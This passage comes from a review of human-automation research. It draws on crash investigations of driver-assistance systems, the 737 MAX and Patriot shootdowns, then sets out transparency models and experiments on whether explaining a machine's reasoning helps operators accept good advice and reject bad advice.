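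The board's conclusion that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash seems too strong. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, but he would not necessarily have learned about the 65 mph threshold from driving it or from the manual. The board could not establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew her car. It is more defensible to say that both drivers had been told to watch the road, and that knowing about the threshold would not have helped a driver who wasn't looking.

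Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reported in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. In a fuller version of the statement carried by ArcaMax, the company called alcohol impairment a key factor. This fits the Philadelphia driver, but in San Antonio the person with a very high blood alcohol level was the Honda driver who died, and police saw no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking.

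Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at these speeds, so the absence of a defect is less reassuring than it sounds. A driver can badly misjudge a machine that is working as its makers intended. Ford and other carmakers stress that drivers must be ready to take over at any time, but Homendy accused them of encouraging people to do otherwise. She showed the hearing a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

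All three people who died were outside the Fords and, like the woman Uber's test car killed, had made no decision about the machine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents could not work out what their aircraft were doing even as they fought to control them, so inattention does not explain the accidents. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) recounts that one plane crashed 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and the other crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

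In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing dangerously high. This set off a false stall warning and conflicting speed readings soon after take-off, so the pilots were already confused when the MCAS software activated. MCAS, which operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, adjusted the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, it paused and then pushed the nose down again.

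Boeing had not described MCAS in the manuals it gave to pilots before the Jakarta crash. The crew's problem was therefore harder than an ordinary mode error, because they had no reason to check for behaviour they had never heard of. The warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but Boeing's software had tied it to an optional gauge, so it did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency.

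Some commentators replied that the pilots did not need to know about MCAS because they had a standard drill for a tail motor that runs by itself, which is to switch off its power. A different crew had done this on the Jakarta aircraft the day before and landed safely. In testimony to Congress, Endsley objected to the long habit of blaming pilots for accidents. She argued that many accidents come from designs that ignore what people can and cannot do, and that blaming the crew leaves the design unchanged.

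The Addis Ababa crash supports her argument but also complicates the case for disclosure. By then Boeing had warned airlines about the danger and reminded pilots of the drill. The crew did cut the power, but they could not move the tail by hand and later switched the power back on. Telling pilots about a hidden behaviour gives them a chance to recognise it, but they may still miss it among several alarms, or recognise it and be unable to recover.

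### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 22 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot tracked another American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

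The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes two crews who were each wrong about a machine. The Patriot's operators were watching for Iraqi missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The object was actually the Tornado, which had begun its descent. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

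They also lacked information that could have made them doubt the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. One set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft had never reached their system, and the Tornado did not respond to the other set, which was working.

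The Tornado's crew almost certainly didn't know this. Their aircraft should have identified itself automatically when a friendly radar queried it, and the navigator had checked that the switches were in the right position. But the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The switches showed only what the crew had selected, not whether the equipment was working. There was a procedure for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but the crew could not follow it without knowing that their equipment had failed.

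Even if everything had worked, the symbol would have been weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose it appeared for every real missile of this type and for only one in 1,000 friendly flights. If 10,000 friendly flights passed for each real missile, there would be ten false symbols for every true one. Designers who expect a heavy missile attack can accept such a rule, but it is much more dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

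The stakes also pushed the operators towards firing. Rejecting a true warning might get them killed, whereas accepting a false one would kill comrades in the aircraft who had no say in the decision. The operators had no time to check the warnings. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. The inquiry supports this, listing the classification criteria, training, missing codes, flight routes and misleading instructions among the causes.

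### What accident reports can show

Investigators can reconstruct a failure in enough detail to identify a glance lasting a fifth of a second, but this depends on what the machine recorded. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's data recorded nothing, so nobody knows whether the car's sensors detected the Honda.

Accident reports are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. Friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. That is consistent with two aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles, but it excludes the friendly aircraft that flew past safely. Car crashes are even harder to count. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems to the US regulator, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total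 for all carmakers. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to the data Tesla's cars send back automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. The figures also leave out every failure that an alert driver caught.

Comparing large numbers of cars is a better way to answer the question. In 2024 Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Nissan and BMW cars that could steer and control their speed at the same time with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The additional features did not lower the crash rate. The newest cars in the study were from 2019, so the result may not apply to hands-free systems like BlueCruise.

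Investigators also have to infer what people were thinking, because the data show whether people relied on a machine but not whether they trusted it. The board blamed overreliance in both Ford crashes, largely because the drivers looked away and did not respond. But it never interviewed the Philadelphia driver, and someone who is drunk and looking at a phone might have crashed in an ordinary car too.

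It is even harder to say whether a different display or warning would have prevented an accident. Engineers can calculate the effect of better brakes. The board worked out that if the San Antonio car had started to brake 146 feet before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76 percent to under 1 percent. There is no such calculation for how a driver would respond to a different display or warning. Europe's car-safety programme, Euro NCAP, expects a monitor to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20, so a monitor built to that standard should have warned him again. But he had already had two warnings, and nobody can tell from his crash whether a third would have kept his eyes on the road. To find out, researchers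 have to stage the same failure for many people and vary what the machine shows them.

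## How can a display show a machine's state, reasoning and next steps?

Someone has to decide what a machine should show people before researchers can vary what it shows. Designers usually call the aim transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings.

In remote control and computer networking, a transparent machine is one that people hardly notice. Someone moving a distant robot arm through a well-designed link feels as if they were handling the object themselves. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), writing about nuclear plants in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this seeing-through transparency. Its opposite, which they call seeing-into transparency, lets the operator observe the machine's responsibilities, abilities and goals, and how it works. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, find a similar ambiguity in public calls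 for more transparent AI. In studies of operators, transparency usually means seeing-into, and it has that meaning in the rest of this discussion.

Hiding a machine's workings can be good design, but it is safe only if nobody will ever need to correct the machine, and designers can misjudge that. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car without explaining itself to the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. Boeing similarly expected the MCAS software on the 737 MAX to work reliably in the background. Early in the design, the company considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but it later merged this with the indicator for another system. In both 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to step in.

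### The SAT model

Since the mid-2010s, the leading guide to designing displays that show a machine's state, reasoning and next steps has been the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asked what a machine would have to show to support each one.

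| SAT level | What the machine shows | What this helps the operator do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, and present or proposed actions | Perceive what the machine is doing |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it takes into account | Understand why |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Project what will happen next |

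For the Recommender in the vehicle task, Level 1 might show "Plan A: boat". Level 2 might add that arrival time matters most on this mission and that the estimate already includes a delay for rain. Level 3 might predict arrival in 14 minutes, or up to 20 if the rain gets heavier. An operator who saw the Level 2 note would know not to add the rain delay again.

In Endsley's account, people build understanding on what they perceive, and projection on what they understand. By contrast, Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate kinds of information, and a display can leave one out. An operator with only seconds to decide may need just the proposed action and its likely result. The ferry's screen could show that the ferry is about to turn left and will pass ten metres from a yacht, without explaining why.

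However, leaving out the reasoning makes it harder for the operator to notice what the machine has missed, because Level 3 shows the machine's own forecast. If the ferry's cameras miss a kayak, the kayak won't be in the forecast either. A Level 2 display that marks every boat the ferry is steering around gives the operator a chance to notice that the kayak isn't marked.

Chen and colleagues did not expect greater transparency to increase trust in every case, because the aim is calibrated trust. A designer therefore can't judge a display by whether operators like the machine better after using it.

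### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Army laboratory applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot's software balances aims that can conflict, such as reaching a rally point soon and keeping enough power for later. It then chooses an action and predicts how much of the robot's resources the action will use.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues built one display for the robot level by level. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe another, which Selkowitz and colleagues used in a 2017 experiment.

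| SAT level | 2015 display | 2017 display | Question about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green, yellow or red icons for the battery, mechanical parts, sensors and communications | Location, goal, resources, surroundings, the squad's state, and the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning | Is it working, and what is it trying to do? |
| 2 | Red and green map zones for shelling, communications and terrain | A symbol for the main motive behind its actions, such as saving time or resources | Do its reasons suit the squad's needs? |
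| 3 | A second set of icons for the resources expected at the end of the route, and changes in opacity to mark uncertain zones | Predicted resource use and arrival time, with auras around uncertain objects in one version | What will happen if nobody intervenes, and how reliable is that forecast? |

Suppose the robot leaves the direct path to the rally point and heads around a hill. A soldier who sees only its movement might think it has broken down or got lost. At Level 1, the display shows that the battery icon is yellow, the other three are green, and the rally point is still the goal, so the robot is working and the detour is deliberate.

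At Level 2, the display shows a red terrain zone across the direct path, and the motive symbol indicates that the robot is saving its resources, so the soldier can compare this priority with the squad's. If the squad is running out of ammunition, a late arrival may be worse than a flat battery, so a robot in good working order could still be making the wrong choice.

At Level 3, the display shows that the robot is due to arrive 12 minutes late with its battery still yellow. It also marks the terrain zone as uncertain, so the robot may be detouring around an obstacle that isn't there. The mark gives the soldier more reason to check the terrain, and the soldier can weigh a 12-minute delay against sending someone to look.

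This example combines features of both displays. The soldier would see the red zone with the 2015 display alone, but would have to guess that the robot had turned because of it. The soldier would know from the motive symbol alone that the robot was saving resources, but not what was threatening them.

### Lyons's model and coactive design

These displays mostly show information about the robot and its surroundings. In 2013 Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published a model in which transparency also covers the machine's information about people. One half of the model resembles SAT and covers the machine's purpose, task, analysis and information about the environment. The other half covers the machine's information about the human, such as whether the person is overloaded, and about how the team divides the work.

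Lyons's model would add two things to the example. One is a list of who is doing what, so that the soldier doesn't assume the robot is watching the rear when it isn't. The other is the robot's estimate of what the squad is doing, which the 2017 display already included. If the display shows that the squad is marching when it is taking cover, the soldier has found an error that four green resource icons would not have revealed and that could make every later decision by the robot unsuitable.

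Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues drew on Lyons's work when they extended SAT in 2018. In their version, the person and the machine share their goals, reasoning and predictions with each other. The machine has to do much more, because it must be able to use what people tell it. The soldier also has more to do, and may have no time to keep a robot informed.

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other during a task. Designers then check whether each can observe, predict and direct the other where the task requires it. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) give plain definitions of the three tests in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*:

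- Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing, how far it has got, and which information and calculations lie behind its advice.
- Predictability means that people can see what the machine intends to do, and what will happen if things continue as they are.
- Directability means that people can change the machine's activities and priorities, stop it, or take control.

Observability largely overlaps with SAT Levels 1 and 2, and predictability overlaps with Level 3. None of the three SAT levels requires directability, although Chen and colleagues recommend it elsewhere in their 2014 report. A common definition of transparency also includes only observability and predictability, according to *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018).

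The difference matters once the soldier has worked out that the robot should hurry. Under SAT alone, a display could be complete and still leave the soldier with no way to act on it. A design that passed the coactive test would include a control for putting time ahead of battery power. The Squad Member's designers planned such controls, which are especially useful when a person has information that the machine lacks. If the soldier has just learned that engineers have cleared the direct path, telling the robot to ignore the terrain zone is better than accepting the detour or switching the robot off.

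Directability also depends on how much time is left to intervene, which SAT doesn't list as a separate item. A soldier can't tell from a forecast of the arrival time how soon the robot will pass the last point where it can turn back.

### The cost of showing everything

A designer who followed all this advice could easily fill the screen. An annotated picture of the 2017 display labels at least 12 elements. If each took half a second to read, a soldier reading them all would look away from the surroundings for at least six seconds. Soldiers don't have to read every element each time, but they still have to find the one they need.

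Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as displays showed more information, unless the machine took over some of the operator's calculations. A display can also combine several facts in one symbol. In Kilgore and Voshell's proposal for choosing among uncrewed vehicles, which Chen and colleagues cite, a larger icon means a vehicle can arrive sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the machine had not chosen the closest vehicle, instead of opening a menu for each one.

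A display that combines too much information can be hard to interpret. In 2014 de Visser and colleagues proposed a compact icon that shows five kinds of evidence about trust in panels of different colours and positions. Chen and colleagues objected that operators would have to memorise many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look almost the same.

People may ignore some information when a display gives them a lot of it. In the 2015 experiment, Boyce and colleagues gave each of three displays to a different group of 15 students, and later asked which parts they had used or found useful. In the group that had resource icons and map zones, 11 students named the zones and 5 named the icons. In the group that also had forecasts and marks of uncertainty, 3 named the zones, 12 named the icons for current resources, and none named the forecasts or the marks of uncertainty.

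The task may explain this result, which looks like overload. The students answered eight kinds of question, such as which resources were green and which hazard the robot had last passed through. None was directly about what would happen next, so the students had little reason to look at a forecast. The groups were also small. The result supports matching a display to the operator's decisions more than it supports leaving forecasts out.

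Extra detail can also make a useful explanation worse. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did better when a machine gave a reason for changing a convoy's route, such as dense fog ahead. When it also gave the age of the fog report, much of the benefit disappeared. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened.

### Explaining before and after the task

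Some of what an operator needs to know doesn't have to be on the screen during the task. Christopher Miller, who helped develop an interface called Playbook for directing uncrewed vehicles, argued in 2014 that a machine can't save people work if they have to follow everything it does and why. In 2021 he proposed spreading explanations over the whole time people and machines work together. People would learn in training how the machine reasons, settle its priorities while planning a mission, and review its surprising decisions in a debriefing.

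Playbook illustrates the planning part. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the operator chooses a prepared manoeuvre, called a play, and starts it with a short command. An operator who already knows the play doesn't need an explanation of every turn, so the display can mainly show which play is running and where the machine has departed from it.

In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie similarly argue that time pressure and complicated surroundings limit how well a machine can make itself understood during a task. Their remedy is shared mental models, meaning that team members have a common understanding of the work and of each other.

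Only information that stays the same can be moved into training and planning. The ferry's operator can learn beforehand that the ferry recognises boats by their outline and may miss a swimmer, but can only find out on the day that there is salt on a lens. Of the eight items about a machine's state listed earlier, its method and limits therefore suit training, while its mode, health, next action and the time left to intervene belong on the display. Its goal can be covered in training unless it can change during the task, in which case it belongs on the display.

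An operator may forget even stable facts, such as a limit that has not mattered for a year, and a software update can suddenly make them out of date by changing the machine's method. Debriefing also comes too late for the mission that went wrong. It can still help on the next one, and it lets people compare what they thought the machine was doing with what it actually did.

### Displays that adapt to the situation

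A display can also change how much it explains during the task. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose this for ships that people supervise from shore. Under one plan they discuss, a single operator would watch up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes on each every hour. Six ships would fill the hour, so the operator couldn't also study a full explanation of every change of course.

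Their framework uses three kinds of input. The first is the ship's state, including its mode, how reliable its sensor data are, which collision rule it is applying, and how close it will come to other vessels. The second is the setting, including traffic, visibility, weather and the quality of the radio link. The third is the operator's state, which the software estimates from signs such as slow responses, workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and situation awareness. From these inputs, the software would choose what to explain, when, and in what form.

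On a clear day in open water, for example, the operator might see only an overview of each ship. If a fishing boat approached in fog, the display could add the planned turn, the rule behind it, the uncertainty in the radar track and an alternative course. If the operator then had to take control, the display could drop most of this and show only what they needed to do so safely. The system would record its explanations and the operator's responses so that designers and regulators could examine them later.

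Zhang and colleagues put forward this framework without testing it. They reviewed 100 studies published up to March 2025 and found that many proposed displays existed only as concepts or in simulation, with little evidence from ships in service.

The framework also has a weakness that better engineering may not remove. The display's risk estimate would depend partly on the same sensors the software uses to steer the ship. If the radar missed a small boat, the software would steer badly and also classify the situation as calm, so the display would show the operator less information when they needed more. A wrong estimate of the operator's state could do similar harm. In the final seconds before both BlueCruise crashes, Ford's monitor classified the driver as attentive, which would not have triggered a change in a display that relied on it.

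Adaptation also gives operators one more thing to track. If an explanation disappears, the operator may not know whether the danger has passed or the software has removed the explanation to give them less to read. This resembles the mode errors that Sarter and Woods described, except that here the display itself has the modes. Designers could reduce the confusion by showing the reason for each change or by letting operators choose the level of detail, although operators would then have to know when to ask for more.

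### Categories without a design

The SAT model doesn't specify what a display should look like, and researchers have built its levels in different ways. The same laboratory studied the Squad Member robot in 2015 and 2017, but information about the robot's surroundings first appeared at Level 2 in the 2015 experiment and at Level 1 in the 2017 one. Marks of uncertainty were part of Level 3 in 2015, while the 2017 experiment tested them as a separate addition. The original report on the model lists a machine's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3.

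Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies like these across several displays, and sometimes within one. They concluded that it was too early to accept SAT as a proven design framework. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models that guide researchers on what a machine should disclose, how and when. SAT is much clearer about what to disclose than about how to disclose it. Boyce and colleagues needed a separate theory of how people interpret signs and symbols to draw their icons.

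This makes experiments harder to compare. Suppose one designer gives the ferry a Level 2 display that reads "Turning to avoid yacht", and another designer's Level 2 display lists all 40 objects the ferry is tracking. Both displays show some of the ferry's reasoning, but an operator can read the sentence in a second and might need a minute for the list. If the sentence helped operators and the list didn't, researchers could not conclude whether Level 2 information helps. They would have to compare the words and symbols on each display, and how long people had to read them.

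The categories are still useful as a checklist. For example, Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed. Anyone listing the constraints behind the car's decisions for Level 2 would have had to write down that threshold and decide whether to tell drivers about it. They would still have had to choose between a symbol, a spoken warning and a page in the manual, and then check whether drivers paid attention to it.

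## Do these displays help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice?

A display can make people better at accepting a machine's good advice without making them better at rejecting its bad advice, or the reverse, so researchers measure the two separately. In most experiments, people who saw more of a machine's reasoning accepted more of its good advice. They caught more of its errors in only some experiments, and in at least one they caught fewer.

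### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them right. An operator with a basic display accepts 66 of the 75 right ones and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The hit rate, the share of right advice that the operator accepts, is 66/75, or 0.88. The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, is 10/25, or 0.40. The operator makes 24 mistakes by rejecting 9 right recommendations (disuse) and accepting 15 wrong ones (misuse).

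Neither rate alone shows how well the operator can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted all advice would have a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero. Researchers therefore add two measures from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on unclear evidence.

Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less convincing to the operator, who accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right recommendations seem more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two overlap, so the operator will make some mistakes wherever the threshold is. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

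Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z*(0.88) is about 1.175 and *z*(0.60) is about 0.253, so d′ is 0.92 and c is −0.71. Suppose the operator gets a new display, accepts 72 of the right recommendations and still rejects only 10 of the wrong ones.

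| Measure | Basic display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Bias (c) | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Mistakes in 100 recommendations | 24 | 18 |

Sensitivity rises by more than half, although the operator catches no more errors. The improvement is real, because an operator who had only become more willing to accept advice, with d′ still at 0.92, would have rejected only about 5 wrong recommendations while accepting 72 right ones. But all of the improvement went into accepting good advice. With the new d′ and the old c of −0.71, the operator would have accepted about 70 right recommendations and rejected about 13 wrong ones, making about the same number of mistakes overall.

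How much the new display helps depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, the display cuts the operator's losses by a quarter. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful, the display cuts them by less than 4 percent.

The fall in c does not mean that this operator has become less careful, because the operator accepts exactly as much wrong advice as before. The operator's threshold for accepting advice is measured from the midpoint between how convincing right and wrong advice are. If the new display makes only right advice more convincing, that midpoint rises and c falls, even though the operator has not lowered the threshold. Researchers usually describe a lower c as a stronger bias towards agreeing, but it is weak evidence of carelessness unless correct rejections fall too.

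### How researchers plant the errors

Much of the evidence comes from several versions of the vehicle task with the Recommender, run by researchers at the University of Western Australia. They designed the displays in consultation with Australia's defence department. With every display, participants have enough information to work out which vehicle is better without the machine's help. After each mission, they learn whether the machine was right.

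In most versions, the basic display adds little except a table whose larger rows mark the scores that carry more weight. The detailed display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on arrival time, discoverability and fuel, with a bar graph for each. Each bar shows the machine's final figure for one vehicle. Symbols above the bar show the hazards the machine took into account and the amount it added or subtracted for each one. A green border marks the bar of the vehicle the machine rates as better.

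The researchers plant two kinds of error. In one, the machine leaves out a hazard on a vehicle's route, so the symbol is missing from the graph. In the other, it includes the hazard but miscalculates its effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hazard that adds 14 minutes to an aircraft's journey when the machine adds only 10. Someone with the detailed display can compare the 10 on the graph with the 14 on the map, while someone who sees only the final figure has to redo the sum to find the error.

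The machine's plan may still be the better one even after a participant finds the error. If the aircraft was already going to arrive 20 minutes after the boat, another four minutes changes nothing. The researchers include harmless errors like this so that participants can't just choose Plan B whenever they see a mistake. To reject bad advice for a good reason, a participant has to notice the discrepancy, correct the figure, and work out whether the correction matters under that mission's weights, while accepting good advice can take only a glance at the green borders.

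### What happened when people saw more

An earlier American experiment with a similar task gave the most encouraging result. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a machine that recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons behind them, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they covered the area. The third added the machine's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

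On three of the eight missions the machine recommended the wrong plan, because of outside information such as a commander's wishes or an intelligence report. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted 87 percent of the right plans and rejected 67 percent of the wrong ones when they saw reasons. When they also saw uncertainty, they accepted 89 percent of the right plans and rejected 81 percent of the wrong ones. The reported gains imply that with plans alone they accepted about 76 percent of the right ones and rejected about 55 percent of the wrong ones.

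These participants got better at both accepting good plans and rejecting wrong ones, and they improved more at rejecting wrong ones. They did not take longer or report a heavier workload. But each person saw only three wrong plans per display, so the rise from 67 to 81 percent means the average participant caught about 2.4 of them instead of 2.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar series of displays in a base-defense task. When participants saw the machine's reasons and uncertainties, they performed better and calibrated their trust better, but took longer to respond. They did not report a significantly heavier workload. The better overall performance could come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both. Bhaskara notes that an early report on this work found the highest hit rate with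 the fullest display, but did not give the statistics needed to judge the difference. That display showed both the machine's uncertainties and the assumptions it used in their place, such as that searchers would find a missing man quickly, which an operator can check against what they know.

The Australian experiments had a more lopsided result. Gegoff and colleagues put 193 students and members of the public into four groups, which differed in whether the machine gave accurate information on 65 or 90 percent of 120 missions, and in whether the display showed only its final figures or also how it had reached them. Participants had up to a minute to choose a plan and judge whether the machine's information was accurate.

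With the fuller display, the hit rate was 0.94 instead of 0.88, and correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18. Participants also rated their workload slightly lower, at 53 out of 100 instead of 58. But they did not catch more of the machine's errors. Among those who used the more reliable machine, the correct rejection rate was 0.65 with the fuller display and 0.67 with the other.

The extra detail helped most with the less reliable machine. People who used that machine without the detail had a lower hit rate than people who used the better one, but the two groups did about equally well once the detail was added. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent the disuse that unreliability causes. Their scoring makes this less certain, because a participant scored a hit only by choosing the right plan and also judging correctly whether the machine's information was accurate.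 Someone who accepted a good plan but wrongly suspected an error in the figures counted as a miss. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people who accepted the same plans as before but judged the machine's information more accurately.

In 2023, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues ran another version of the vehicle task in which participants also had other work to do without the machine's help. In 2024, Tatasciore and Shayne Loft tested people under time pressure. In both experiments, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the detailed display raised sensitivity, but it helped participants accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. Participants also became more inclined to agree with the machine. The detail did not protect them from the effects of the extra work or the time pressure. In the 2024 experiment that added confidence information,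 hit rates improved in the same way, but correct rejections did not improve.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt even on the gain in sensitivity. In the study, 73 students used a machine that was right 80 percent of the time. Each completed 50 missions with the basic display, 50 with the detailed one and 50 in which they could choose between the two. The hit rate rose from 0.88 with the basic display to 0.92 with the detailed one, so each person accepted one or two more of the 40 right recommendations in a set. The value of c fell from −0.30 to −0.48. Sensitivity did not improve, and the correct rejection rate was, if anything, lowest with the detailed display.

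The researchers suspected that two features of the task had reduced the benefit of the detailed display. Participants had only six seconds to study the hazards before each decision, and the basic and detailed displays came in mixed order, which might have stopped people from developing a routine for reading the detail. The researchers removed both features in a second experiment with 88 new students. The hit rate again rose with the detailed display, but overall accuracy still did not improve, although the researchers' pooled analysis of the laboratory's experiments favours the detailed display.

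When a machine is usually right, people can do better just by agreeing with it more often. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between ships in a simplified simulation. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, participants followed its advice more and did the task better. Explaining a good machine can thus improve results simply by persuading people to use it, which is useful but doesn't prepare them for when it is wrong.

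### When more detail made things worse

A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found the opposite of what Mercado and colleagues had found. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people in the 2021 experiment who saw more of the machine's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice, leaned further towards agreeing with the machine, and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The shift towards agreeing cannot be just a by-product of how researchers calculate c, because the participants accepted more of the machine's errors.

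The US Army's convoy experiments, in which adding the age of a fog report made a useful explanation worse, show in more detail how extra information can do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two of them. In the first, 60 people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town while watching camera pictures for threats and answering messages from their commanders. A program called RoboLeader suggested a change of route whenever a map icon marked a possible danger ahead.

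Each participant received 18 suggestions over three missions, and 6 of these were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by using the commanders' messages, which stated whether a danger was real or had passed. For example, if RoboLeader suggested a detour around fog after a message had reported that the fog was gone, a participant who remembered the message would stay on the original route. Some messages were meant for other units, so participants also had to pick out the relevant ones.

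Twenty people saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another 20 also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog". The last 20 saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. The numbers below are averages per person.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestion | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
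| The suggestion and a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| The suggestion, a reason and the report's age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People correctly rejected about 46 percent of the wrong suggestions when they saw no reason, 81 percent when they saw a reason, and 56 percent when they also saw the report's age. They rejected right suggestions at about the same rate in each group, and the small differences could be due to chance. The reason therefore helped people almost entirely by making them better at rejecting bad advice, the reverse of the pattern in the Australian experiments.

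Wright and colleagues attribute the relapse to ambiguity. Participants had no rule for deciding when a report was too old to use, so they may have left the decision to the machine. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how participants interpreted the age of a report. They may instead have taken the time stamp as a sign of thoroughness, since those who saw it gave RoboLeader the highest trust scores, significantly higher than those who saw only the reason.

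The same people also scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the reason on questions about what was around them, and scores on questions about what would happen next rose across the three groups. Yet these people accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the reason-only group. Knowing more about a situation evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will use the one fact that shows a suggestion is wrong. Designers who test a display only by asking people what they noticed could miss an increase in wrong suggestions accepted.

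In the second experiment, participants also received information about possible dangers on the alternative route. Giving a reason now made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Adding the report's age seemed to do harm again, since participants performed worse and decided faster. The large benefit in the first experiment may therefore have depended on participants having little other information.

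### Why don't people catch more errors?

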